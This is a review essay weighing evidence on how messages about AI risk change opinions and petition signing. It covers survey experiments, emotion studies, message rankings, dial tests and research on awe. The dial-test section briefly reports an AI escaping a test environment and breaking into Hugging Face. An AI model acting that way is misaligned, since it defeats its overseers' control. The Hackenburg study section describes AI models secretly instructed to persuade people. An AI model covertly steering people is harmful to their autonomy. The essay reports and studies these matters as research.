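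Battiston and colleagues argue that speeches about AI moderate people's views instead of hardening them. They coded people's initial opinions from an open-ended question at the start of the survey. The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention only among initially pessimistic people, and the pessimistic speech raised concern about jobs mostly among initially optimistic people. They think people whose views have become more moderate move away from petitions that take a side, and they see this as a reason why politicians hesitate to campaign on AI.

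The petition results only partly fit this account. The balanced speech cut support for the optimistic and pessimistic petitions by a combined 4.8 points but raised support for the balanced petition by only 1.3. Most of the people it moved away from taking a side signed nothing, although they could have signed the balanced petition. The overall drop in willingness to sign was also concentrated among people who had expressed no clear opinion about AI and jobs, and who therefore had no strong view to soften.

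Reassurance could explain the drop after the optimistic speech. Someone who hears that AI will create jobs and that a politician is handling the matter has less reason to sign anything. The balanced speech may instead have given undecided people arguments on both sides and left them less sure which petition to choose. Battiston and colleagues did not measure how sure people felt or whether they thought a petition would make a difference.

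The survey itself could also have caused the drop. People who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, while the control group went straight to the policy questions. Tired or irritated people may decline a petition whatever they have read. If this effect lowered willingness by three points in all three speech groups, the pessimistic speech must have raised it by nearly four to end up level with the control group.

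Comparing the speech groups with each other avoids the problem, since they all did the same work. Readers of the pessimistic speech were about 3.8 points more willing to sign than readers of the optimistic one, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A control group that read an equally long speech on another subject and answered the same kind of questions would show whether the pessimistic speech made people more willing to sign or the other two made them less willing.

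The extra questions also led some people to quit the survey. The speech groups ended up 16% to 20% smaller than the control group, and younger, poorer and less educated people were more likely to leave at that point. Battiston and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on these traits and got slightly stronger results, but reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as patience.

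They also report that the drops roughly doubled, to 6.4 and 6.5 points, when they kept only people who made few mistakes on the questions about the speeches. They suggest that the main results may therefore understate the true effects. But the control group wasn't asked these questions, so this analysis removes nearly a third of the speech readers and nobody from the control group. The drops may be larger only because careful readers are choosier about what they sign.

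### Between saying and signing

Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition. Only 320 people did, about 3% of the sample and roughly one in fifteen of those who had said yes. The balanced petition received 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%.

Some of this gap is due to the procedure. The researchers wanted to put the link next to the question, but the polling company did not allow it, so people had to finish the survey and then visit another website. By then they had little reason to continue. Signing publicly also attaches a person's name to an opinion. Battiston and colleagues added about 30 fake signatures to each petition in advance, partly so that people would not worry about standing out.

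Signatures on Change.org were not linked to the speech each person had read, so the experiment cannot show how any speech affected signing. Even with that link, the experiment would have been too small to detect a plausible effect. If actual signing fell in proportion to stated willingness, a drop of three percentage points in willingness would mean a drop of 0.2 points in the share who signed, or about five people in a group of 2,700. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in signing from 3% to 4% would require about 5,300 people per group.

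Battiston and colleagues calculate that a 3% signing rate would produce 6.8 million signatures in the US. Reaching that number would require showing the petition to every adult after a paid survey on the subject, so the figure reflects the size of the population more than the likely result of a campaign.

The changes in opinion did not last either. Two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or in support for any policy. If these participants were split evenly among the four groups, the follow-up could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a smaller lasting effect. About half of them said they had become more active on the issue or would become so, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues, but the follow-up could not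 verify this.

### Fear, anxiety and anger

Psychologists have a theory of why a frightening message might change opinions without prompting action. People feel fear when they face a clear and immediate danger to themselves, and they try to escape it. They feel anxious when a danger is uncertain and in the future, and they look for information and may act to relieve the feeling. They feel angry when something is unfair, usually when someone is to blame, and they want to confront whoever is responsible. If this is right, a message that makes people angry at a careless company should produce more petition signatures than one that makes them afraid of a machine.

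Renström and Bäck (2021), in *Emotions during the Covid‐19 pandemic*, tried to separate the three emotions. In early April 2020 they randomly assigned 1,072 Swedes to read one of two news articles of about 300 words. One described the danger of the virus and the strain on hospitals, to arouse fear and anxiety. The other described people who ignored the health agency's advice and travelled, to arouse anger. Participants rated their emotions, then said whether they would consider five political actions: sharing information on social media, posting or commenting on social media, signing an online petition, contacting politicians or authorities, and discussing the government's measures with friends.

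The articles changed readers' emotions as intended, though weakly. Readers of the article on the virus felt more fear (by 0.26 standard deviations) and more anxiety (0.24), and readers of the article on rule-breakers felt more anger (0.15). Yet the two groups were about equally willing to act, averaging 3.44 and 3.58 on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

The case for treating the emotions separately rests on a mediation analysis. With the other emotions held constant, each extra point of anxiety was associated with 0.24 points more willingness to act, and each extra point of anger with 0.13 points more. Fear had no significant association (−0.07). Renström and Bäck suggest that the effects of anger and anxiety cancelled out, because the article on rule-breakers aroused more anger but less anxiety. They estimate that it raised willingness to act by 0.04 through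 anger and lowered it by 0.05 through anxiety.

The effects could really cancel out, but the analysis can't establish this, because people who follow the news closely may be more anxious, angrier and more active to begin with. The finding about fear also depends on the statistical model. On its own, fear correlated with more willingness to act (0.18), and the link disappears only when the model compares people who are equally anxious. The survey asked about "alarm" as a sign of fear and "worry" as a sign of anxiety, which is a fine distinction for respondents. The experiment also had no control group that read no article, so it can't show whether either article made people more willing to act.

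Randomised evidence on anger is less encouraging. Algan and colleagues' wildfire videos made people much angrier but had no detectable effect on their willingness to sign petitions, though the petitions were on unrelated subjects. Nobody has yet run an AI experiment in which some people read about an accident that happened after a company ignored warnings, others read about the same accident with no one to blame, and both groups are asked to sign a petition immediately afterwards.

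### Watching AI do one's own job

Battiston and colleagues' speeches did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to automation or AI, so any effect on opinion must have come mostly from concern about workers in general. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig used a more personal treatment. According to a European University Institute seminar abstract, they surveyed around 6,000 workers in 98 occupations in Germany, Italy and the US, and showed some of them a video of ChatGPT performing the most frequent core task in their own occupation.

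On average, the video made workers more optimistic about the technology's impact, but a substantial share felt more threatened. The threatened workers became more supportive of regulating technology and warmer towards "backlash" parties, while the optimistic ones became less supportive of regulation. According to the abstract, threatened workers also supported redistribution more, but Battiston and colleagues report that the video changed support for AI regulation and an automation tax but not for classic redistribution.

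The average therefore combines two opposite reactions. However, workers who felt threatened may have been less secure beforehand and already inclined to change their views on regulation, so comparing them with optimistic workers provides weaker evidence than the average effect of the video.

An earlier British experiment also found that contact with AI tends to reassure people. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, studied 1,041 working-age adults in July 2023. People who used ChatGPT during the study felt no more at risk, became more positive about the technology and were less likely to support government limits on AI. Campaigners who demonstrate what AI can do to alarm people may therefore lower support for the law they want. Neither experiment shows whether the people who did feel threatened would take political action.

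### Conversations that led to signatures

The best evidence on how opinion relates to action comes from a British study whose petitions were mostly not about AI. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults. Most participants had a text conversation of about seven minutes with an AI model secretly instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling or antibiotics. The petitions covered causes including voting reform, child poverty, trees and the welfare of pigs. The one closest to AI regulation was a petition from the campaign group Liberty against facial recognition.

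The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and submitted the form. People could do this within the study, straight after the conversation. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026.

The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, with about 1,000 participants for each. One strategy, "emotional activation", tried to arouse empathy and moral outrage through vivid images, accounts of how others feel and talk of injustice. Others included helping people plan when and how to sign, drawing them into a series of small commitments, giving them facts about the issue, and showing how individual actions add up to results.

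| Strategy | Rise in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, chosen by the AI | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Small commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Emotional activation, identity, anticipated regret and evidence that individual actions matter all fell between the last two rows. The overall average implies that these four strategies raised signing by about 19 points on average. Emotional activation therefore increased signing, but not noticeably more than the alternatives. Participants' ratings indicated that the strategies broadly aroused what they were meant to, so a lack of feeling does not explain why emotion did no better.

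This result counts against the view that emotion is the key to action, though the study tested outrage and empathy, not fear or hope. Evidence that individual actions matter also ranked fourth at best, although health theories suggest that efficacy information should help most with action. However, all eight strategies included the same instruction to get the person to sign, and the control group's conversations were on unrelated subjects. Much of the effect may therefore come from a patient conversation that ends with a request, regardless of the arguments used.

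Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the conversations that changed opinions most led to the most signatures, and found no sign of this. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With only eight strategies, the true value in the second experiment could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Both correlations compare versions of the conversation, not individuals, so a person who changed their mind may still have been more likely to sign than one who didn't.

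The pattern behind the correlations is more persuasive. Conversations that people said taught them more also changed their opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but did not lead to more signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. Some strategies did not significantly change opinions, yet every one raised signing by at least 16 points.

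The conversations seem to have changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and to have increased signing mostly among those who did. About two thirds of Americans already want more regulation of AI, so a message could get many of them to sign without changing their opinion. In a survey that measures only support, the message would appear to have failed.

Battiston and colleagues' speeches set out a politician's position without asking the reader for anything, and the petition came several screens later. The British participants spent seven minutes on one cause and could sign immediately. They were also paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that campaigners could easily get the same attention from unpaid people.

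## Message rankings, dial tests and before-and-after surveys

Few campaign groups can recruit thousands of people and randomly assign them to messages, so many use cheaper methods. They ask people to rank several messages, record reactions while people listen to a script, or ask the same questions before and after an event. These methods can help a campaigner choose between drafts, but the main examples of their use on AI messages did not compare people who received a message with similar people who did not.

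### The Seismic ranking

On October 20 and 21, 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for rules on AI, showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI's dangers, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

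The test used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, a form of best-worst scaling. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Each of the 18 messages therefore appeared about 3.3 times per person and about 3,540 times in all. A simple score for a message is its best picks minus its worst picks, divided by the number of times it appeared. A message picked as best 1,100 times and as worst 700 times would score (1,100 − 700) / 3,540, or about 0.11. Possible scores range from −1 to 1.

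Every set produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero, and some messages will score below zero however persuasive they are. Suppose the jobs messages would each lead eight more people in a hundred to sign a petition, the extinction messages three more, and the others something in between. The extinction messages would come last with negative scores, even though they worked. If every message were ten points less effective, so that all of them put people off signing, the scores would be the same. Analysts often use a statistical model instead of simple counts, but its scores are relative too.

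Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a neutral message to the list, or by asking after each set whether any of the four messages would make the person act. Seismic's result lacks such a reference point, so it shows only that people found messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction. It does not establish Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public".

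The score also measures how often people rank a message first or last, not how strongly it moves them. Suppose one person in ten always ranks a message about extinction first and would sign a petition only after reading it, while the other nine always rank it last. Its score would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A message about inequality that nobody ranked first or last would score 0, even if it never led anyone to sign. A campaign that needs a few committed volunteers could be wrong to drop the extinction message.

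### What the ranking leaves open

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but did not give participants the chance to do either. There is reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would lead people to act. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a pessimistic speech about AI and jobs raised willingness to sign a petition by less than a point.

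The test varied the content and style of the arguments but did not measure the emotions people felt. Warnings about a risk did better than appeals to consensus or storytelling on both jobs and children, but theme mattered more than style. Each theme had three messages, so one weak sentence can lower the score of a whole theme. This happened with mental health, where people disliked a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages averaged zero.

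Each message was shown often enough to make its score fairly precise, with a margin of error between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on how consistent each person's choices were. That precision applies only to the 18 sentences tested, not to other messages about extinction. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

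All the authors work for Seismic, the agency Blue State or the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they acknowledge no outside funder. They share the goal of reducing catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to do badly. But they had a theory to support, because they argue in the same paper that people avoid thoughts of death. Seismic's survey that June had also pointed to jobs and relationships as promising themes.

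### Ratings tell a different story from ranks

A second study from October 2025 asked people to rate worries one at a time instead of choosing between them. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports a survey for the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 Americans, recruited through the site's own platform, Positly, rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Superintelligence ranked 13th, but every concern except the possible suffering of AI systems averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

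A theme's rank also depends on what else is on the list. Jobs came first among Seismic's six themes but fourth among Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns, behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, none of which Seismic tested. The questions also differ, and people can worry about scams without wanting to contact a legislator about them.

Clearer Thinking's study also included a small experiment in which a random half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the others also read a longer description with examples. The longer version raised average concern by 0.14 points, which chance could explain. Travis M. concludes that extra detail does not meaningfully increase concern, but the study was too small to show that. Three quarters of participants averaged above 2 and the median was 2.63, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The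 effect was therefore about 0.15 standard deviations, and a study with 200 people per group would miss a true effect of that size about two times in three.

### Do rankings predict persuasion?

Campaigners use MaxDiff because it is cheap and simple. Priorities USA's *New Study Gives Progressives an Advantage on Policy Messaging* (2022) recommends it to Democrats partly because it needs few respondents and "captures backlash". The plain version cannot detect backlash, because a message that drives people away and one that persuades slightly less than the rest would each finish last.

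Asking people which messages they find persuasive also doesn't show whether those messages persuade them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers asked people to rate many messages encouraging precautions, and several scored significantly higher than a standard message. They then randomly assigned people to see one of four messages or none. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports that all four raised intentions to follow health advice compared with no message, but across three studies none consistently did better than the standard one, despite the differences in ratings. The effect seems to have come from the reminder of the virus that all the messages shared.

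Expert predictions can't replace testing messages. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked political professionals and members of the public to predict which messages would change minds. According to AlphaGalileo's news release on the study, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, the study used 172 written messages, and both groups did barely better than chance. This is only indirect evidence against MaxDiff, which asks people which message they find most compelling themselves, not which will persuade others.

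A campaign that runs randomised tests can often compare messages using a survey question instead of tracking behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) draws on 317 studies and finds that messages' relative effectiveness is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues found an exception, in which the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The 317 studies are broader evidence, but probably few of them tested anything like a conversation that ends with a request to sign.

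### Dial tests and the Hugging Face break-in

In a dial test, people turn a dial or move a slider as they listen to show how they are reacting from moment to moment. The method is good at finding the sentence where a message loses support. *UK Compass*, a report on British voters, describes a dial test of five policy messages about AI. The strongest named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what to do about it.

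The research firm Engagious ran dial tests in the US on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, 2026, with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered catastrophic risk, and ended with six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch".

In July the script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the script instead described how OpenAI's AI had escaped from a test environment that July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident,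 and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

A documented break-in may well be more convincing than a prediction, particularly to people who distrust the person predicting. But the August script also admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanizing instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts, and the August groups met after weeks of further news about AI. The new script probably also stirred different emotions, so horror at the break-in could have mattered more, or less, than the evidence it provided.

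The groups were also small. Engagious published no numbers, but focus groups usually have about ten people, so each round would have had about 20 conservatives. If eight of 20 had found catastrophic risk plausible in July and 13 of 20 in August, that rise of 25 percentage points could be due to chance.

The July groups had already supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The break-in therefore seems to have changed people's beliefs about risk more than which rules they wanted. Conservatives in both rounds preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. In August, some liberals doubted that government would enforce the rules competently or that companies would obey them. In the health theories, these are doubts about response efficacy, which a more frightening story would not remove.

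Engagious named no client. Its preferred script was in favour of regulation, and participants found the opposing "techno-optimistic" script unconvincing, including its promises about health and its picture of AI as an endlessly patient tutor. This result depends on how well the opposing script was written. *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026) describes a randomised test by the consultancy Teneo, which has an interest in winning support for AI. In a survey of 2,004 British adults, only one of Teneo's pro-AI arguments measurably changed opinion, but it raised support for AI from 45% to 56%.

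That 11-point gain is probably an overestimate, because an argument is more likely to stand out from several if chance has inflated its effect. If Teneo had split the sample into five groups of 400, an argument would have needed to move support by about seven points to be statistically significant, so the test may have missed smaller effects from other arguments. Still, random assignment makes this stronger evidence than either round of dial tests, and the result shows that advocates of regulation should expect at least some effective opposition.

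### Messengers and party

Engagious's July result suggests that conservatives and liberals respond differently to warnings from company heads. The script did not vary who gave the warning, so conservatives may have distrusted these three men, disliked arguments from authority in general, or found the danger implausible no matter who described it.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a January survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, in which people read quotations about AI without being told who had written them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI should cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI works against working people. Thirty-eight percent agreed with Sam Altman's hopes for science, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen's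 view that developing AI is a moral obligation.

These figures measure agreement with the statements, not persuasion. The Pope's statement is also much easier to accept than Andreessen's, since few people oppose moral discernment. The institute, which chose the quotations, has publicly warned against federal laws that would block state regulation of AI, so it has reason to welcome the finding that stern statements do better than enthusiastic ones. The finding is consistent with other polls, though.

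Toscano and Stone also randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, then asked people whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's reports of changing their vote too literally, but random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair.

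To test messengers properly, a researcher would keep the wording of a warning fixed and randomise the name attached to it. Detecting a difference between parties takes a large sample, because it means comparing the messenger's effect in one party with its effect in the other. If naming a company head raised support by 0.2 standard deviations more among liberals than among conservatives, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 780 people in each of four groups, or over 3,100 in all, far more than a focus group can include.

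### One evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended an event at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction from AI. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched both sets of answers for 89 people (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

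People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose by only one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer.

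The lack of a control group matters less here than it would in a study lasting months, because little else could have changed people's minds in an hour. The bigger problems are that people knew which answer the speaker hoped for, had just answered the same questions, and may have left early if they were unimpressed. Forty people answered only the first survey. Even if none of them had changed their minds, the average rise would still be over four points, so early departures alone would not explain the rise.

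The organisers could have created a control group by randomly assigning half the audience to answer only before the talk and the other half only after it. With 90 people in each half, they could reliably detect a change of about 0.4 standard deviations, so they would need to pool several events to detect smaller effects. People might still give answers to please the speaker.

The larger difficulty is that the attendees were not typical of American voters. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. That left little room for an increase, and the figure ended at 96%, although strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The survey had no question about regulation.

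People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who said they had heard little about it raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. This fits the idea that arguments about AI move people most when the arguments are new to them, but Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People impressed by the talk may have decided afterwards that they had known little, which would produce some of the same pattern. Harvard's science division and library hosted the event with the Harvard Book Store, a separate business. The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper themselves, so nobody independent of the event assessed whether it worked.

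Before-and-after comparisons are much weaker evidence over longer periods. Trippenbach and colleagues use Google search data to argue that warnings about extinction have not created interest in regulation. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the major events of the AI safety movement, then rose in late August 2025 with news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The timing suggests that the news raised interest in regulation, but politicians were responding to the same story, so people may have searched for regulation because it was in the news rather than because they had come to want it.

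### Asking people whether they changed their minds

The cheapest method is to skip the first survey and ask people how a message affected them. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans, including 20 friends and relatives, each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk from AI, 25 per text. About 80% reported becoming more concerned, and about 80% reported becoming more supportive of federal regulation. A story about gradually losing control to AI scored highest, but the differences between the texts could be due to chance.

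Those percentages are far higher than any effect in the randomised experiments, where an article on AI's risks raised support for regulation by 0.12 standard deviations. The question itself probably explains most of the gap. People who have just read a worrying text can easily say it made them more concerned, even if their opinion of regulation would have been the same without it.

Companies use the same kind of figure to argue the opposite case. *The Two Distinct Realities of AI Adoption* (Holtz and Hobson, 2026) reports that the communications firm FGS Global surveyed more than 7,000 people in seven countries and that 37% became more positive about AI after hearing about its benefits. That figure alone doesn't show the overall change, because others may have become more negative. At Harvard, 33% of people raised their estimate of the risk, 7% lowered it, and most left it unchanged.

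Wilson paid about $126 to recruit the 80 participants who were not friends or relatives, or $1.57 each. At that price, a randomised comparison with 1,300 people reading a text and 1,300 reading something unrelated would cost about $4,100. A sample of that size would be enough to detect the small effects on support for regulation that the larger experiments have found.

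## Awe at AI and its effect on attitudes

Campaigners mostly try to worry people about AI, while companies and journalists often try to amaze them, for example by showing a machine doing something viewers thought only a person could do. Theory does not settle whether awe should increase or reduce support for regulation, and the evidence is indirect. Researchers have studied consumers' awe at AI, and how the awe people feel when watching nature videos affects their policy views.

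### What counts as awe

Keltner and Haidt (2003), in *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion*, identified two judgements in every clear case of awe. People judge that something is vast, either physically, like the Grand Canyon, or conceptually, like eternity. They also find that it does not fit their understanding of the world, which they then have to revise. A warehouse full of servers is vast but easy to understand, and a phone that suddenly gets better at taking dictation is surprising but not vast, so neither meets both conditions. A program that can hold a conversation on any subject may be both vast and hard to understand.

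Five other judgements give awe its flavour: threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural. For AI, the most important is probably threat. In *The dark side of the sublime*, Gordon, Stellar and colleagues (2017) tested whether vast and threatening things such as tornadoes arouse a more negative variant of awe, and found that this threat-based awe involved uncertainty and powerlessness and came with more fear. In *The Curious Case of Threat-Awe*, Chaudhury, Garg and Jiang (2022) argue that it is a mixed emotion rather than a purely negative one. If so, an article about an AI that outwitted its makers could both frighten and fascinate a reader, and a survey question that measured only the amount of awe could not distinguish that reader from one who was simply delighted.

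### What awe might do to support for regulation

The simplest prediction is that awe at AI increases support for it and perhaps weakens the demand to restrain it. Skurka, Eng and Oliver (2022), in *On the Effects and Boundaries of Awe and Humor Appeals*, similarly suggest that awe at scientific achievements could build support for genetically modified foods or nanotechnology. Many older experiments also found that people in a good mood examine arguments less carefully and rely on shortcuts, such as the number of arguments or the author's eminence.

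Awe seems to be an exception to that pattern. In *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing*, Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld (2010) asked 398 students to write about a memory, which was seeing a panoramic view for the first time in the awe group and doing the laundry in the control group. The students then read nine arguments for making a final exam compulsory. Some read strong arguments, such as that graduates' starting salaries had risen by over $6,000 at a university with the exam, and others read weak ones, such as that most friends of a professor's son approved of it. The strong arguments were about equally persuasive in every emotion group. The weak arguments persuaded the awe group less than the control group (p = 0.034), whereas amusement made weak arguments more persuasive.

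In a second experiment, 337 students read a short story. The awe group's story was about a first visit to the Eiffel Tower. The students then read a weak essay on stricter grading, credited to a Harvard professor, and awe again made it less persuasive. The groups were small, however. In the first experiment, only about 30 to 35 people felt awe and read the weak arguments, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. The true effect is probably smaller than the observed one. Parmley, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Persuasion Processing*, found that weak arguments swayed people who felt serene more easily than people who felt awe, but that comparison alone can't show whether awe improved people's judgement or serenity impaired it.

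Closer scrutiny would weaken a company's vague promise to cure every disease about as much as a campaigner's vague warning of doom. In these experiments, the awe came from a scenic view and the arguments were about exams or grades. When AI is both the source of the awe and the subject of the argument, people may treat their amazement as evidence that a company's promises are true.

Awe also makes people feel small. Skurka and colleagues expect this to increase support for laws, because people who feel less important also feel more connected to others and more willing to back collective efforts. Threat-based awe may work differently. According to Negami, both kinds of awe shrink the sense of self, but the threat-based kind brings more powerlessness and fear. *Awe experiences associated with feelings of self-smallness lead to feeling more threatened*, a study of 220 people, also links smallness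 to threat. Its title implies that feeling small makes people feel threatened, but feeling threatened may make people feel small.

*Small but still Significant* (Edwards et al., 2025) reports four experiments in which people rated themselves before and after feeling awe. Awe made them feel smaller but not insignificant, so pleasant awe seems unlikely to make citizens feel that their efforts are pointless. A message that presents AI as both vast and menacing is more likely to do so, and could discourage people from signing a petition even if it persuaded them that the law should change.

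### Who finds AI magical

The most detailed research on awe at AI is about consumers. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, studied whether people who know more about AI are more willing to use it. They first surveyed 432 people in four groups. In each group, between 64% and 74% predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would target AI products at customers who knew more about the technology.

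Seven studies found mostly the opposite. The researchers tested people's knowledge with multiple-choice questions in all but the comparison of countries, and measured willingness to use AI in several ways. The table gives the correlations between knowledge and willingness in the first six studies, calculated from the published test statistics. A negative correlation means that people who knew less were more willing to use AI.

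| Participants | Measure of willingness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI products | −0.60 |
| 234 US undergraduates | Using a chatbot for writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Reported use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the same four statements | −0.07 |
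| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The largest correlation is the least informative about individuals. The country scores came from an index of AI job titles, programming activity and coursework, which reflects the knowledge of a country's specialists more than that of ordinary people. Richer and better-educated countries also scored higher on the index and were less enthusiastic. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for income, education and life expectancy, the estimated effect fell by about a third but remained statistically significant.

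Their explanation is that people who don't know how AI works find it magical. Writing jokes seems to require a sense of humour, so a program that writes them is more amazing to someone who can't see how a machine could do it without one. In the fourth study, people who knew less about AI agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". The fifth study also asked about awe, for example whether thinking about AI gave people goosebumps or made them feel they were witnessing something grand.

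On that study's seven-point scales, someone who answered 10 of the 17 knowledge questions correctly would score about 0.7 points higher on awe than someone who answered 15, but only 0.2 points higher on willingness to use AI. The less knowledgeable person would also rate AI as about 0.35 points less capable and be about 0.45 points more afraid that it would harm humanity.

The two remaining tests support the theory more directly. In the sixth study, the gap between more and less knowledgeable people was smaller for tasks that seem to need calculation instead of human qualities. In the seventh, Tully and colleagues randomly assigned 1,006 people to judge either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, or tasks such as checking a newspaper's facts. People who knew less were more willing than those who knew more to let AI write the editorial, but less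 willing to let it check the facts.

Tully and colleagues did not randomise knowledge or awe, and they measured awe only in the fifth study, where the link between knowledge and willingness was weakest. They used a mediation analysis to attribute that link to magic and awe, but it has the same weakness as Roniger's, because people may call AI awe-inspiring if they are already keen on it.

All seven studies measured use of AI, not support for policy. People who knew less about AI were more awed and more afraid, so they might well want both to use it and to have the government control it. In Roniger's data, greater fear went with more support for a regulator, and Navigator found that most frequent AI users wanted more regulation. Tully and colleagues suggest that marketers could emphasise AI's magic to people who know little about it, and warn that explaining how it works may make it less appealing.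 But that doesn't mean explaining AI would increase demand for regulation, because in the same data people who knew more were less afraid.

### Waterfalls and climate policy

In a preregistered experiment on climate change, Skurka and colleagues tested whether awe changes views on policy. They randomly assigned 1,507 American adults from an opt-in panel to watch a video lasting just over a minute. The awe videos showed waterfalls, snowy mountains and the night sky with uplifting music. The humorous videos showed the same footage with a comedian's parody of a nature documentary. The control videos were about travel tips or how factories make household objects. Both kinds of nature video described the Earth as either "awesome" or "hilarious" and ended by asking viewers to take action on climate change or air pollution.

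The awe videos aroused more awe than the humorous videos (by about 0.5 standard deviations) and the control videos (by about 0.6). The awe was pleasant, since viewers who felt more of it also felt more joy (a correlation of 0.54) but no more fear. The next table shows the effects on climate views in standard deviations, converted from the published coefficients by assuming that the groups were equal in size. The figures in parentheses could be due to chance.

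| Outcome | Awe compared with control | Humour compared with control | Awe compared with humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.25 | 0.13 | (0.13) |
| Perceived risk of climate change | 0.23 | 0.15 | (0.08) |
| Support for four low-carbon policies | 0.23 | (0.06) | 0.17 |
| Intention to take political action | 0.34 | (0.11) | 0.23 |
| Intention to change own habits | 0.23 | (0.04) | 0.21 |

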